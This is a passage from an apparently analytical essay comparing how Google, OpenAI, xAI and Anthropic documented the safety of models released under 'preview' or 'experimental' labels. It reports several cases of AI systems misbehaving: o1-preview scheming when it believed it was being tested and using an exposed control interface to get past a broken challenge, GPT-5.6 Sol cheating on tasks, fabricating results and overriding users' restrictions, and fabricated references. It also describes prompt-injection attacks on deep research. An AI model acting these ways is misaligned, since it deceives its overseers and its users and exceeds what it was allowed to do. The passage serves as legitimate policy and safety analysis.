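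Doshi's fuller explanation, that the card would come with the production launch, fits the dates only slightly better. If the production launch was the stable release on 17 June, Google published the card 62 days early. Google may instead have thought of the paid preview as the production launch, since Kavukcuoglu had linked prices to "scaled production use". In that case the card was due on 4 April and was 12 days late. However, Google's developer documentation warned at the time that previews might not be suitable for production, so customers would have had no reason to see the preview as the production launch.

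Between 3 and 16 April, Google changed the label, began charging, came under heavy criticism in the press and had two more weeks to write the card, so this one case cannot show which of these led to the card's publication. It seems most likely that the card was not ready in March, that Google was working on it, as the spokesperson had said on 2 April, and that the criticism did not delay it.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking

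Two slightly older models help show whether the label mattered. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experimental model on 11 December 2024 and made it generally available on 5 February 2025, according to its release notes. On 3 April, 57 days later, TechCrunch reported that Google had still not published safety documentation for it. The "experimental" label could not explain the missing documentation, because the model was no longer experimental. By Doshi's account, its card should have come out in February.

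Google eventually published a card, which described the model's image output as experimental "as of the publishing date". Google moved image generation to preview on 7 May, so the card probably appeared between early April and early May, two to three months after the model became generally available. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was labelled experimental, appeared 22 days after that model's release.

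Google may have had a good reason for this that was unrelated to labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a smaller, cheaper model, and the company may have thought it fell outside promises that cover only the most capable systems. But the same reasoning would count against Google in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company advertised as the best in the world on many tests.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking never lost its "Experimental" label. Google opened it to programmers on 19 December 2024 and released an improved version on 21 January 2025, but Google's release notes list no stable version. It was Google's first "thinking" model, one that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and Google later built the same ability into Gemini 2.5. In the autumn of 2025 the company scheduled all versions for shutdown on 2 December, 348 days after the first one opened. As with Gemini 3 Pro, Google would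 never have owed a report under a rule that applied only to the finished version.

The label was also a poor guide to who could use a model. On 28 March 2025, Google listed both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash Thinking as "experimental" in its mobile app for Workspace customers. Anyone with the app could use 2.5 Pro, but the older and weaker Flash Thinking was still limited to people with Gemini Advanced.

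Gemini 2.0 Pro had a similar history. Google released it as an experimental model on 5 February 2025, and by 4 April Willison was reporting that Google would retire it in favour of Gemini 2.5. In late April, Google published some of 2.0 Pro's results on hacking as a comparison in the longer card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had already replaced 2.0 Pro by then.

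## How other labelled models were documented

Other companies also released strong models under provisional names, so other releases can show whether a missing report usually goes with the label. The table covers ten releases between September 2024 and June 2026, eight with a label and two without. "Open" means anyone could use the model after an ordinary sign-up, free or paid, and "restricted" means only people or organisations the developer had picked could use it. The last column gives the number of days from first outside access to the first safety document.

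| Model | Release label | Opened | Access at first | First safety document | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Preview | 12 September 2024 | Open: ChatGPT subscribers and the heaviest API users | System card | 0 |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | None | 2 February 2025 | Open: dearest ChatGPT plan | System card | 23 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Beta | February 2025 | Open | None by mid-July 2025 | Over 130 |
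| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Research preview | 27 February 2025 | Open: dearest ChatGPT plan and paying API users | System card | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Experimental | 25 March 2025 | Open: subscribers and programmers, then everyone from day 4 | Model card | 22 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | None | 9 July 2025 | Open | Model card | 23 to 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Preview | 18 November 2025 | Open | Model card and framework report | 12 at most |
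| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Preview | 19 February 2026 | Open | Model card with a summary of severe-risk tests | 9 at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Preview | April 2026 | Restricted | System card | Came with the release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Limited preview | 26 June 2026 | Restricted | System card | 0 |

Some figures are ranges because the developer dated its documents only by month. Google dated both Gemini 3 Pro documents November 2025, for example, so they appeared at most 12 days after the release and quite possibly on the same day. xAI's card for Grok 4 came out in August.

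### Two OpenAI previews with same-day reports

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model (Google calls these "thinking" models), on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) called it an "early preview" and told users to expect regular updates. It could not yet browse the web or read uploaded files, and subscribers could send it only 30 messages a week. The model was therefore unfinished, and its use was at least as limited as that of the free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro six months later.

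The announcement referred readers to a system card dated the same day (OpenAI, 2024). Unlike Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it included results on severe risks. Under its Preparedness Framework at the time, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories and could release only those that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. It rated o1-preview medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for hacking and for acting autonomously. The card explained the biological rating in terms a non-specialist could follow, stating that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not help beginners make one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills.

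OpenAI also named its outside testers, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo gave the model a goal that conflicted with its developers' goals, then let it find evidence of whether it had been released. When the evidence suggested it was being tested, the model sometimes behaved as the developers wanted and wrote in its reasoning that it would pursue its own goal after release. Apollo concluded that the model was capable of simple scheming that shows up in its output. It did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe that way, but it warned that its tests could not rule this out and recommended monitoring the model in high-stakes uses.

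METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. It found the models no better than the best public model at long tasks, but said it could not put a confident upper limit on what they could do. OpenAI published both the finding and the caveat three days after the tests ended. A company can therefore publish late results from an outside tester within days.

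Some of the findings would have been useful to ordinary users from the first day. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 of the model's responses and flagged 0.8% as deceptive. In about half of those, the model gave a false answer although its reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was false. This mostly happened when users asked for references and the model made up plausible links. A student or journalist who read the card on 12 September would have known to check every link.

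Other disclosures were less flattering to OpenAI. In one hacking exercise, the server the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that OpenAI's staff had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a modified copy of the server that printed the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless in context but wrote that it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning the model had gathered extra resources when its goal was out of reach.

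The card also shows how a developer can report on a model that is still changing. OpenAI ran its hacking tests on a near-final version, which solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The released version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. This large increase supports the worry that results on an unfinished model go out of date. OpenAI dealt with this by publishing both sets of figures and explaining why the rating was still low.

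OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the company said it was sharing the model this way to understand its strengths and limitations. Five weeks later, Google's Tulsee Doshi gave a similar reason for experimental releases, saying they were for collecting feedback. OpenAI still published a system card with the preview. The announcement linked to the card's "detailed results", and Willison (2025) noted its publication the same day in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*.

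In the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI (2025) again gave a medium overall rating, with the same four ratings as o1-preview. Apollo judged the risk of scheming lower than for o1, the full version of o1-preview, and higher than for the older GPT-4o. METR had seven days with an earlier version and estimated that GPT-4.5 could reliably finish about half of tasks that take a person 30 minutes. METR cautioned that tests like its own, done only after a model's training is complete, support only limited assurances about safety.

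OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 less thoroughly than o1-preview in one respect, because it did not hire people to attack the model directly. Instead, it reused the hardest attacks that people had devised against two earlier systems, o3-mini and deep research, and explained that these were still difficult enough to be informative. The results support this, since GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to only 51% of the first set and 46% of the second. OpenAI's reason concerned the quality of the available tests and would have applied equally to a finished model.

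The voluntary promises cover only the most capable models, and OpenAI evidently had trouble deciding whether GPT-4.5, its largest model, counted as frontier. A version of the GPT-4.5 card that leaked before the announcement contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI removed the sentence from the final version and that a spokesperson called it inaccurate, but a copy on OpenAI's own servers, dated the day of release, still has it. In this case the classification made no difference to what the public received, because OpenAI had prepared a full report even while it was describing the model as less than frontier.

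### Deep research: a late report without a label

Between those two releases, on 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. It ran on a version of o3, a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released. At first only subscribers to the most expensive plan could use it, for up to 100 queries a month. *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while the next best model scored 13.0%. The comparison favours deep research, which could browse the web and run code. At launch, OpenAI did not call the product a preview, a beta or an experiment, and it did not publish a system card.

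The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that the release went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments to report on "all new significant model public releases". His argument is stronger for the White House commitments, because the quoted phrase comes from their text and the Seoul text has no such sentence. He also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who was sad that there wasn't a system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming".

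On 3 February, a day after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its announcement. OpenAI said it had run safety tests and framework evaluations on the early version of o3, had rated the model medium risk, and would publish a system card when it widened access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card on 25 February, the day all Plus users got the tool. The card came 23 days after the launch, compared with 22 days for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

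OpenAI had justified its delay by the small number of people with access, whereas Doshi justified Google's by the stage of the release. OpenAI also kept people better informed than Google did while they waited. It gave an overall risk rating after one day, linked the report to a specific event, and published on time by its own rule. Google gave no results on severe risks until day 34.

Still, OpenAI could have published much of the card on the first day. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company completed its framework evaluations before launching the tool to the first subscribers. It used the following weeks for more human probing and automated testing of selected risks, so part of the card was new, but the rest was presumably ready at launch, or close to it.

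The part most useful to early users covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page so that an AI system reading the page follows them. OpenAI said such an attack could make deep research recommend the wrong product or reveal something private from the conversation, such as a password for a programming service. OpenAI trained the model to resist these attacks and stopped it from building its own web addresses, which could have carried stolen data. Before the extra training, between 1.5% and 4% of text attacks succeeded, as did up to 18.5% of those that used images. Afterwards, only one of the five kinds of attack still worked, in 0.5% of attempts with text and 2.6% with images. OpenAI warned that real attackers would use more advanced methods than its tests did.

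OpenAI's launch announcement included none of this. The limitations it listed were made-up facts, poor judgement about rumours, overconfidence and formatting errors. Users were uploading files and pasting in code during those 23 days, and a company deciding whether to let its staff do so would have wanted to know about prompt injection. The safeguards were probably already working, since OpenAI said it had added them before the launch, but users had no way of knowing what they were or how well they worked.

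OpenAI's ratings make the late card look stranger. The summary page, OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, has a scorecard that rates the tool medium in every category:

| Category | o1-preview | Deep research | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hacking | Low | Medium | Low |
| Autonomy | Low | Medium | Low |
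| Days before the system card | 0 | 23 | 0 |

By OpenAI's own measure, deep research was the riskiest of the three, but only the other two, which had labels, came with reports at launch. GPT-4.5 came out two days after the deep research card, so the same teams could produce a report on release day within the same month. OpenAI may have thought of deep research as a product feature rather than a new model, and so might not have planned a card from the start. However, its note of 3 February covers the model and the feature together, and by then OpenAI accepted that it owed a card.

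### Previews for chosen partners

By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also using "preview" for releases limited to a few organisations. At Google, by contrast, a preview model is usually available to anyone with an account.

OpenAI began a limited preview of its three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026. Sol was the most capable of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards and planned to make the models generally available in the coming weeks. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published the same day, said that OpenAI was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and had told the government who they were.

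OpenAI could have excused a delay by saying that the model was a preview and hardly anyone could use it. It published a system card anyway and put "Preview" in the title, which is a sensible way to tell readers that the document describes an early stage.

The card also included unfavourable findings. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR tested the model before launch and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Cheating here means reaching the right answer through a shortcut, such as hidden test cases, without solving the problem.

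Sol's shortcuts made METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The result was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If it excluded those attempts, the result was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it did not consider any of these figures robust. It did reach two conclusions that mattered for the release, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI systems that improve themselves.

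Readers were better off with these unclear results than with no report. Anyone planning to let Sol run unattended learned on the first day of the preview that it cheats, which a single score would not have shown. A company that wanted to delay a report could point to results like these and say, truthfully, that the testing had not produced a clear answer yet.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026), an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also reported biology results from the testing group SecureBio, which examined a version of Sol without guardrails. That version scored 68.3% on a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge, compared with 59.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. It also received the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on several other expert-level tests.

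Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called the card "a light read" by his standards and said it lacked the detailed work on alignment and model welfare that he would expect from Anthropic. He still found enough in it to conclude that Sol tends to override its users' restrictions and has a problem with lying. He was comparing two companies' system cards for very capable models, and the difference he saw was in the companies' habits.

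He also quoted OpenAI's explanation that the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards would hold up against misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. This is a better safety argument for a preview than anything in Google's documentation, because testing with a small, known group of users is a good way to find out that a safeguard does not work. But it only justifies limiting who gets access, and does not justify telling those users less.

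Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It let only selected organisations use the model and released it with a full system card. If the norms of software development generally led to lighter documentation for labelled models, we would expect to see it with a model that was both a preview and closed to the public.

### Google's next two flagships

Google shortened its delay in publishing results on severe risks between April and November 2025. The first such results for Gemini 2.5 Pro came more than a month after the model's release. Google opened Gemini 3 Pro Preview to the public on 18 November and published two documents about it that month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has a table of results on severe risks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains the methods and gives more detail.

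The model card does not contain the word "preview". Google listed where people could use the model, including the Gemini app, the API and its AI-powered search mode, and gave November 2025 as both the "Published" and "Model Release" date. In its safety documentation, the company therefore treated the opening of the preview as the release.

The framework report also implies that the preview of Gemini 3 Pro counted as a deployment. In it, Google DeepMind said that it tests for dangerous abilities "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model", and that it had found Gemini 3 Pro acceptable for deployment. Since the model never left preview, that finding can only have applied to the preview. In April 2025 Google's defenders could at least have argued that an experimental release did not yet count as deployment, but it would be hard for Google to argue that now.

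Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, apparently the same set on which Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4, but it solved none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. It reached the alert threshold for hacking, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but not the critical level. Its answers on biology and chemistry were accurate but mostly saved time, and they lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need.

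The report also includes history that would have been hard to learn otherwise. When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, it could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Further analysis convinced the company that it had not. Google then updated its framework to focus on the extra harm a model would do in practice, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro is more capable in general, so readers might wonder how much of that result comes from the model and how much from the new framework. Google DeepMind argued that the new version is better calibrated to real harm. Because the change is on record, experts can dispute it.

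Google also reported what its outside testers had found, which it had not done in the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those who examined chemical and biological risks found that the model could save time for people with technical training but gave little help to people without it, and sometimes hindered them. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels. In these passages Google called the testers "third party evaluator(s)" and did not name them, so the complaint about anonymity in the open letter from British members of parliament still applied.

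Google DeepMind disclosed that both Google and its outside testers had mostly tested a slightly earlier version of the model. It said the final version was not materially more capable and described the limited extra tests it had run to check. OpenAI had handled the same problem this way for o1-preview, but it also reported the new scores.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out as a preview three months later with less documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long and refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Pro card in ten places, including for the model's known limitations and main risks. A short update is reasonable for a model that Google built on its predecessor. But to understand Google's leading model, people had to rely on documents about an older one that Google shut down 18 days after releasing the new one.

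The severe-risk results are more of a problem. Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro under its framework and summarised it in a table. For more detail, it referred readers to the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. That report describes the methods but predates Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it cannot contain the new model's results. Google did not publish a separate report on the new model with the card.

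The table's contents vary by subject. For machine-learning research, Google DeepMind reported that the model scored 1.27 on a set of research-engineering tasks, where 1 is the level of a human expert, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. For situational awareness, Google reported that the model succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model could reliably solve.

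The card gives no figures for hacking. According to its table, the model "shows an increase in cyber capabilities compared to Gemini 3 Pro" and reached the alert threshold again, but did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level. Hacking was the only area in which Google's alert had been triggered, and the previous model had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set. A security specialist would want to know whether the new model solved any of the 13 challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had failed. The card also does not mention outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

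Google may have withheld the hacking scores because it decided that a smaller step between models justifies a smaller report. The voluntary promises also allow companies to withhold scores that would help attackers, but that reason seems unlikely here, since Google had published the equivalent scores for two earlier models. In either case, the preview label cannot explain the omission, because both models were previews when Google published their cards.

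### xAI

xAI is the company where a label would have been most convenient. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 as a beta, and by the time it released Grok 4 in July, it had published no safety tests for either, nor for any earlier version. Fortune reported this in Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and asked the company whether a system card for Grok 4 existed or would be published. xAI did not answer.

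So xAI did not cite the beta label to Fortune or give any other reason. The label could not have been the reason in Grok 4's case, because that model had no beta label. The only defence came from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI. He denied that the company had done no safety testing and said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

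Google was in roughly the same position in early April, except that it had said a report was on its way. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's silence "reckless" and pointed out that nobody could tell which tests the company had run, whether it had run them properly, or whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone outside xAI could have made the same complaint.

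Meanwhile, users were finding problems. Nolan reported that an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in the week before the article, and that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, including ones about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked up what its maker thought. The company changed the model's standing instructions and published the new ones.

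A system card would not necessarily have prevented any of this, since developers miss things in testing and xAI may not have looked for this particular behaviour. But with a card, people would have known in July which risks the company had checked. They had to wait until August, when xAI published its first model card, for Grok 4.

xAI's obligations were also lighter than those of the other three companies, because it had signed only the looser Seoul text. This may be part of the reason for its record. It cannot be the whole reason, since that text also endorses public reporting on what a model can do.

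### The label or the company?

The eight labelled releases in the table include some of the best documented models and one that had no documentation for months. Reports for the two unlabelled releases each took more than three weeks, whereas we would expect them to be faster if labels led to later reports. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also still had no published safety documentation 57 days after it lost its experimental label in February 2025.

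These releases are well known, several of them because their documents were late, so they are not a random sample. We can't infer from them how often labelled models lack reports, or whether a label makes a report more likely. They do show that a label is neither necessary nor sufficient for a delay.

In 2025, a model's developer was a better guide than its label to whether it would have a safety report. OpenAI published reports on release day for three of its four releases, Anthropic published a full card for a model that almost nobody could use, and xAI published nothing until six months after releasing Grok 3. Mowshowitz also noticed differences between companies when comparing system cards for models of similar ability.

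But the company is not a perfect guide either. OpenAI was late in documenting deep research but prompt with GPT-4.5 three weeks later. Google kept the public waiting for documentation of Gemini 2.5 Pro but published two documents for Gemini 3 Pro within days, although both models were open to everyone and had a provisional label. Between the two releases, Google received criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open letter from members of parliament, and European rules for such models began to apply. It is difficult to say which of these had the most effect, but all of them put pressure on Google to publish for reasons unrelated to how finished the model was.

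The on-time cards show that an unfinished model cannot have a finished report, but that this doesn't matter very much. OpenAI's hacking scores for o1-preview were out of date by the time of release. METR tested an early version of GPT-4.5 and could not get a reliable result for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's outside testers tested an older version of Gemini 3 Pro. In each case the developer or the tester stated the problem in a sentence or two and published on release day, or within days of it in Google's case.

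The reports that came late were on the whole no better than those that came on time. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after release, yet it is the shallowest document in the table and has no results on severe risks. The o1-preview card came out on the day of release, with results from two outside testers and ratings in four categories. There is a little evidence that reports come out on time because they are shallower. OpenAI did not have people try new attacks on GPT-4.5, and it used the extra weeks before the deep research card for further testing, some of which the card includes.

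A developer's size may also matter. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have large safety teams that can work in parallel with training, while a small developer with its first strong model might need a few extra weeks for the same work. That would be a fair reason to ask less of small developers, but not of Google in March 2025 or of xAI, which had the money to train models that competed with Google's.

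## The case for lighter documentation, premise by premise

Tulsee Doshi's explanation to TechCrunch contained three reasons why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card: the release was limited, Google wanted feedback before a production launch, and it had already run its safety tests. Google's plan for one detailed technical report per model family supplies a fourth. People who defended the company online against the open letter from British members of parliament added two more. The six reasons make a stronger argument together than any of these people made alone:

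1. An experimental or preview release is limited.
2. Its purpose is to collect feedback on a model that will change.
3. A report on a changing model soon goes out of date, so one full report per model family serves readers better.
4. The developer tests for danger before the release anyway, so only publication waits.
5. No promise fixes a publication date.
6. Waiting for the paperwork would delay useful releases and the early discovery of faults.

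If all six hold, a developer may publish its safety documentation later, or publish less of it, for as long as the label lasts.

### Is the release limited?

Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to every user of its free app five days before Doshi gave her explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, noted both the missing system card and the "experimental" label, and objected that this was "a rather widespread release". Kahn and Nolan reported that by mid-April Google was also making the model widely available to American college students. Doshi's explanation would be hard to fault if experimental releases were trials with a few hundred people, since such trials can do little harm and few readers would expect a long public report on them.

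The best reply is that Google capped how much each free user could do, and caps do reduce some dangers. Someone who wants a model to break into computers by itself may need it to take hundreds of steps, so the free tier's limit of 25 requests a day for programmers would slow them down a lot. But someone who wants help planning a biological attack needs only a few good answers and can spread the questions over months. The cap was also easy to avoid, because Google began selling programmers a much higher limit the day after Doshi's interview.

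The premise was false for Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time Doshi relied on it. It is true of some other labelled releases, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened only to selected organisations, so readers can't tell from the word "preview" alone whether the premise is true of a given release.

### Feedback on a model that will change

Wanting feedback is a good reason to release a model early, but it is much harder to see why it would justify publishing less about the model.

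People who try out an unfinished model are unpaid testers, and they would test it better if they knew what the developer had already found. If Google knew in March that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered Google's hacking alert, it could have published that finding. Security researchers could then have spent April probing that ability, and companies could have reported the attacks they were seeing.

Public feedback also reveals only some faults. Ordinary users notice made-up facts and preachy refusals, but they are unlikely to notice that a model can help with a difficult step in making a weapon, because few of them ask and fewer could judge the answer. The developer has to look for that itself, and users' comments have little effect on whether its findings are ready to publish.

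Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the objection more bluntly, telling Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. It is fair to reply that a carmaker has to recall vehicles one at a time while Google can change or withdraw a model for everyone within hours, but withdrawing a model does not undo whatever it has already helped someone do. Google also said it had done the safety tests and was late only with the report. Even if we think of the model as a prototype, the comparison with cars still counts against Google, because test drivers know they are in a prototype and their employer tells them about its known faults before they set off.

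The premise does support the more modest conclusion that if a model will change soon, its report should be marked as provisional and readers should expect revisions.

### Do early reports go out of date?

There is evidence on both sides of this premise. Developers are bad at keeping documents current. According to the *AI Transparency Atlas*, major capability updates, changes in training and new safety measures "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to a model's documentation. If a company published a card for every preview and then updated none of them, readers might be worse off than with one careful report at the end.

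Google's testing policy offers another reason for lighter documentation. Google assumes that model abilities grow fairly smoothly, so if one model stays below the alert thresholds, the same tests can also cover the models that soon follow it. By the same reasoning, a single report could cover a family of models.

How quickly would a March report on Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone out of date? Google's May card allows a direct check, because it has results for the March version and its May successor side by side:

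| Test | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, newer set: easy challenges solved | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Hacking, newer set: medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Hacking, newer set: hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Breaking content rules on text prompts, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | −7.0 points | −8.6 points |
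| Following instructions while staying safe, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | +4.3 points | +10.9 points |

The hacking results barely changed, from 21 of 48 challenges to 22. Everyday behaviour changed more, and the model's advantage in following instructions more than doubled. A March report would therefore still have been accurate in May on what mattered most for severe risks, but would have needed revising on tone and obedience.

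This evidence comes from only one pair of models six weeks apart. OpenAI's hacking scores for o1-preview rose sharply just before its release, which is evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Google's assumption about smooth growth is a better argument for an early report than for a late one. It justifies saying less about later versions of a model only if readers already have results for the first. The assumption no longer applies once a model passes an alert threshold, so in April 2025 outsiders needed to know which thresholds the model had passed.

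Kevin Bankston had feared that one report per family would leave out the versions that Google adapted for particular uses. But Google published a separate card for one such version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), on 1 August. This was useful because Google had at first been unsure whether Deep Think was below its critical level for weapons, and a family report finished in June could not have covered this.

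Early publication also lets a developer correct its mistakes in public. In the May card, Google used METR's method to recalculate the March model's results on machine-learning research. If it had waited to publish until the model family was finished, readers would have seen only the final figures and not known that the measurement was open to dispute.

### Tested but not published

Doshi's claim that Google had already run its safety tests does the most to make the delay sound harmless. If it is right, the public was as safe on 25 March as it would have been if the report had been published, and the delay affected only when people could read it.

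Kahn and Nolan reported that Bankston saw two possible explanations for the late and thin model card. Either Google had not finished its tests, or it had finished them but was withholding the results as a matter of policy.

The gaps in the first card and Google's reliance on its Gemini 2.0 results both fit the first reading. Google had also been slow to report before. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that the company had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*).

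The second reading has support too. In its first card, Google listed the framework tests among the work it had done "prior to release". Gülen also describes a policy much like the one Bankston guessed at, under which Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and keeps some safety findings for a separate audit. Bankston's exact version does not fit the dates. A policy tied to the label would fit Doshi's words better, but if that was the policy, Google broke it within two weeks by publishing a card for a model still in preview.

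A third possibility is probably closer to the truth. Google may have finished the routine tests before the release, and finished or nearly finished the framework tests, without anyone planning to write up the results for publication by launch day. Large organisations often work like this, but the published evidence is not enough to establish whether it happened here.

On the first reading, the premise is false, and the lack of a report hid how much Google did not yet know. On the second, the premise is true but weakens the case for waiting, because results that already exist are the part of a report that takes the least work to publish.

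A defender could reply that developers need time to interpret raw results before publishing them. This is true, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, requires a report to include at least some statement about how long the relevant safety staff had to consider the results before deployment. Full credit requires a rough figure. But that time comes before release. A developer that has decided a model is safe enough to release must already have interpreted its results, at least well enough to make that decision. If the interpretation was still going on after 25 March, Bankston's first reading applies.

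Asking readers to accept this premise on trust is also a problem. Transformer argued that when companies regulate themselves, transparency is the only way to enforce good practice. Google's statement that it had tested the model was some evidence, since lying about that would be risky for a large company, but a company that had tested badly could honestly have said the same. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told reporters that even the card, once published, was too sparse to verify Google's commitments. Gülen also complains that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. That is slightly unfair, since Google listed the framework's tests in one line, but it gave no results from them.

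### Did Google break its Seoul commitments?

None of the three voluntary promises sets a date for a model's report, so the fifth premise is true as stated. The disagreement is about how much the lack of a date excuses.

In an online debate about the open letter from members of parliament, Google's defenders pointed out that signatories at Seoul promised to "publicly report" what their models can do, without specifying when. On this view, a company that publishes three weeks late has kept its word, even if the wait is annoying.

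The critics answered that people make promises in ordinary language and listeners fill in the obvious parts. A report on a model's dangers is useful mainly to people who are deciding whether and how to use the model. Anyone who hears a company promise such a report will therefore assume that it comes with the model, and the company knows this. If Google meant something else, it could have promised, for instance, to publish within two months of a release, or to test its best model every four months instead of reporting on each one.

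The strongest point on Google's side is that the Seoul signatories set a deadline for their general safety frameworks but not for reports. That makes it hard to argue that Google violated the wording of the commitments by publishing on day 22, but it may still have fallen short of what people had reasonably understood it to promise.

PauseAI accused Google of breaking only the spirit of the first commitment, on assessing risks before deployment, but the letter of the eighth, on explaining the role of outsiders. This charge was more careful than some headlines suggested.

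On the first commitment, supporters of the letter said the delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested thoroughly before the release and had used no outside testers. Google's later admission to TIME about the UK AI Security Institute supported their case, and some concluded that no other outsider could have had the model before its release either. That is a plausible guess, but Google gave a date only for the institute. The text in AGORA's copy also asks for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so the charge on this commitment remains unproven.

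The eighth commitment is more awkward for Google. In April, the company did not answer Fortune's question about government testers, and it named some of its testers only at the end of August.

Google has two possible defences. The first is that the eighth commitment refers to the process of assessing risks in general, so a general description of how the company uses outside testers might be enough, without details for each model. This is the better defence, though it is hard to reconcile with Google's refusal to answer a direct question about its most important model. The second is that the commitment has no date. But if that were enough, a company could never break a promise of this kind, because it could always say that the explanation was coming. On any natural reading, Google was in breach of this commitment from April until it answered TIME.

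At least one of Google's defenders in the online debate eventually agreed that the company had not fully complied, but did not think the commitments mattered much. The defender argued that most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally before any release, so a public launch is the wrong moment to focus on. Critics replied that openness about public releases is better than nothing and is what Google had promised. The defender's argument is a reason to want new commitments that require earlier reports, and it would be odd to conclude from it that the existing commitments allow later ones.

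The defenders also said, fairly, that other companies had done worse. Nolan mentions Meta, whose card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. This affects how much blame Google deserves compared with its competitors, but not whether a label excuses a delay.

Even if the fifth premise completely excused Google, it would show only that the company was free to wait. Whether waiting was a good idea depends on the other five premises.

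### What waiting would cost

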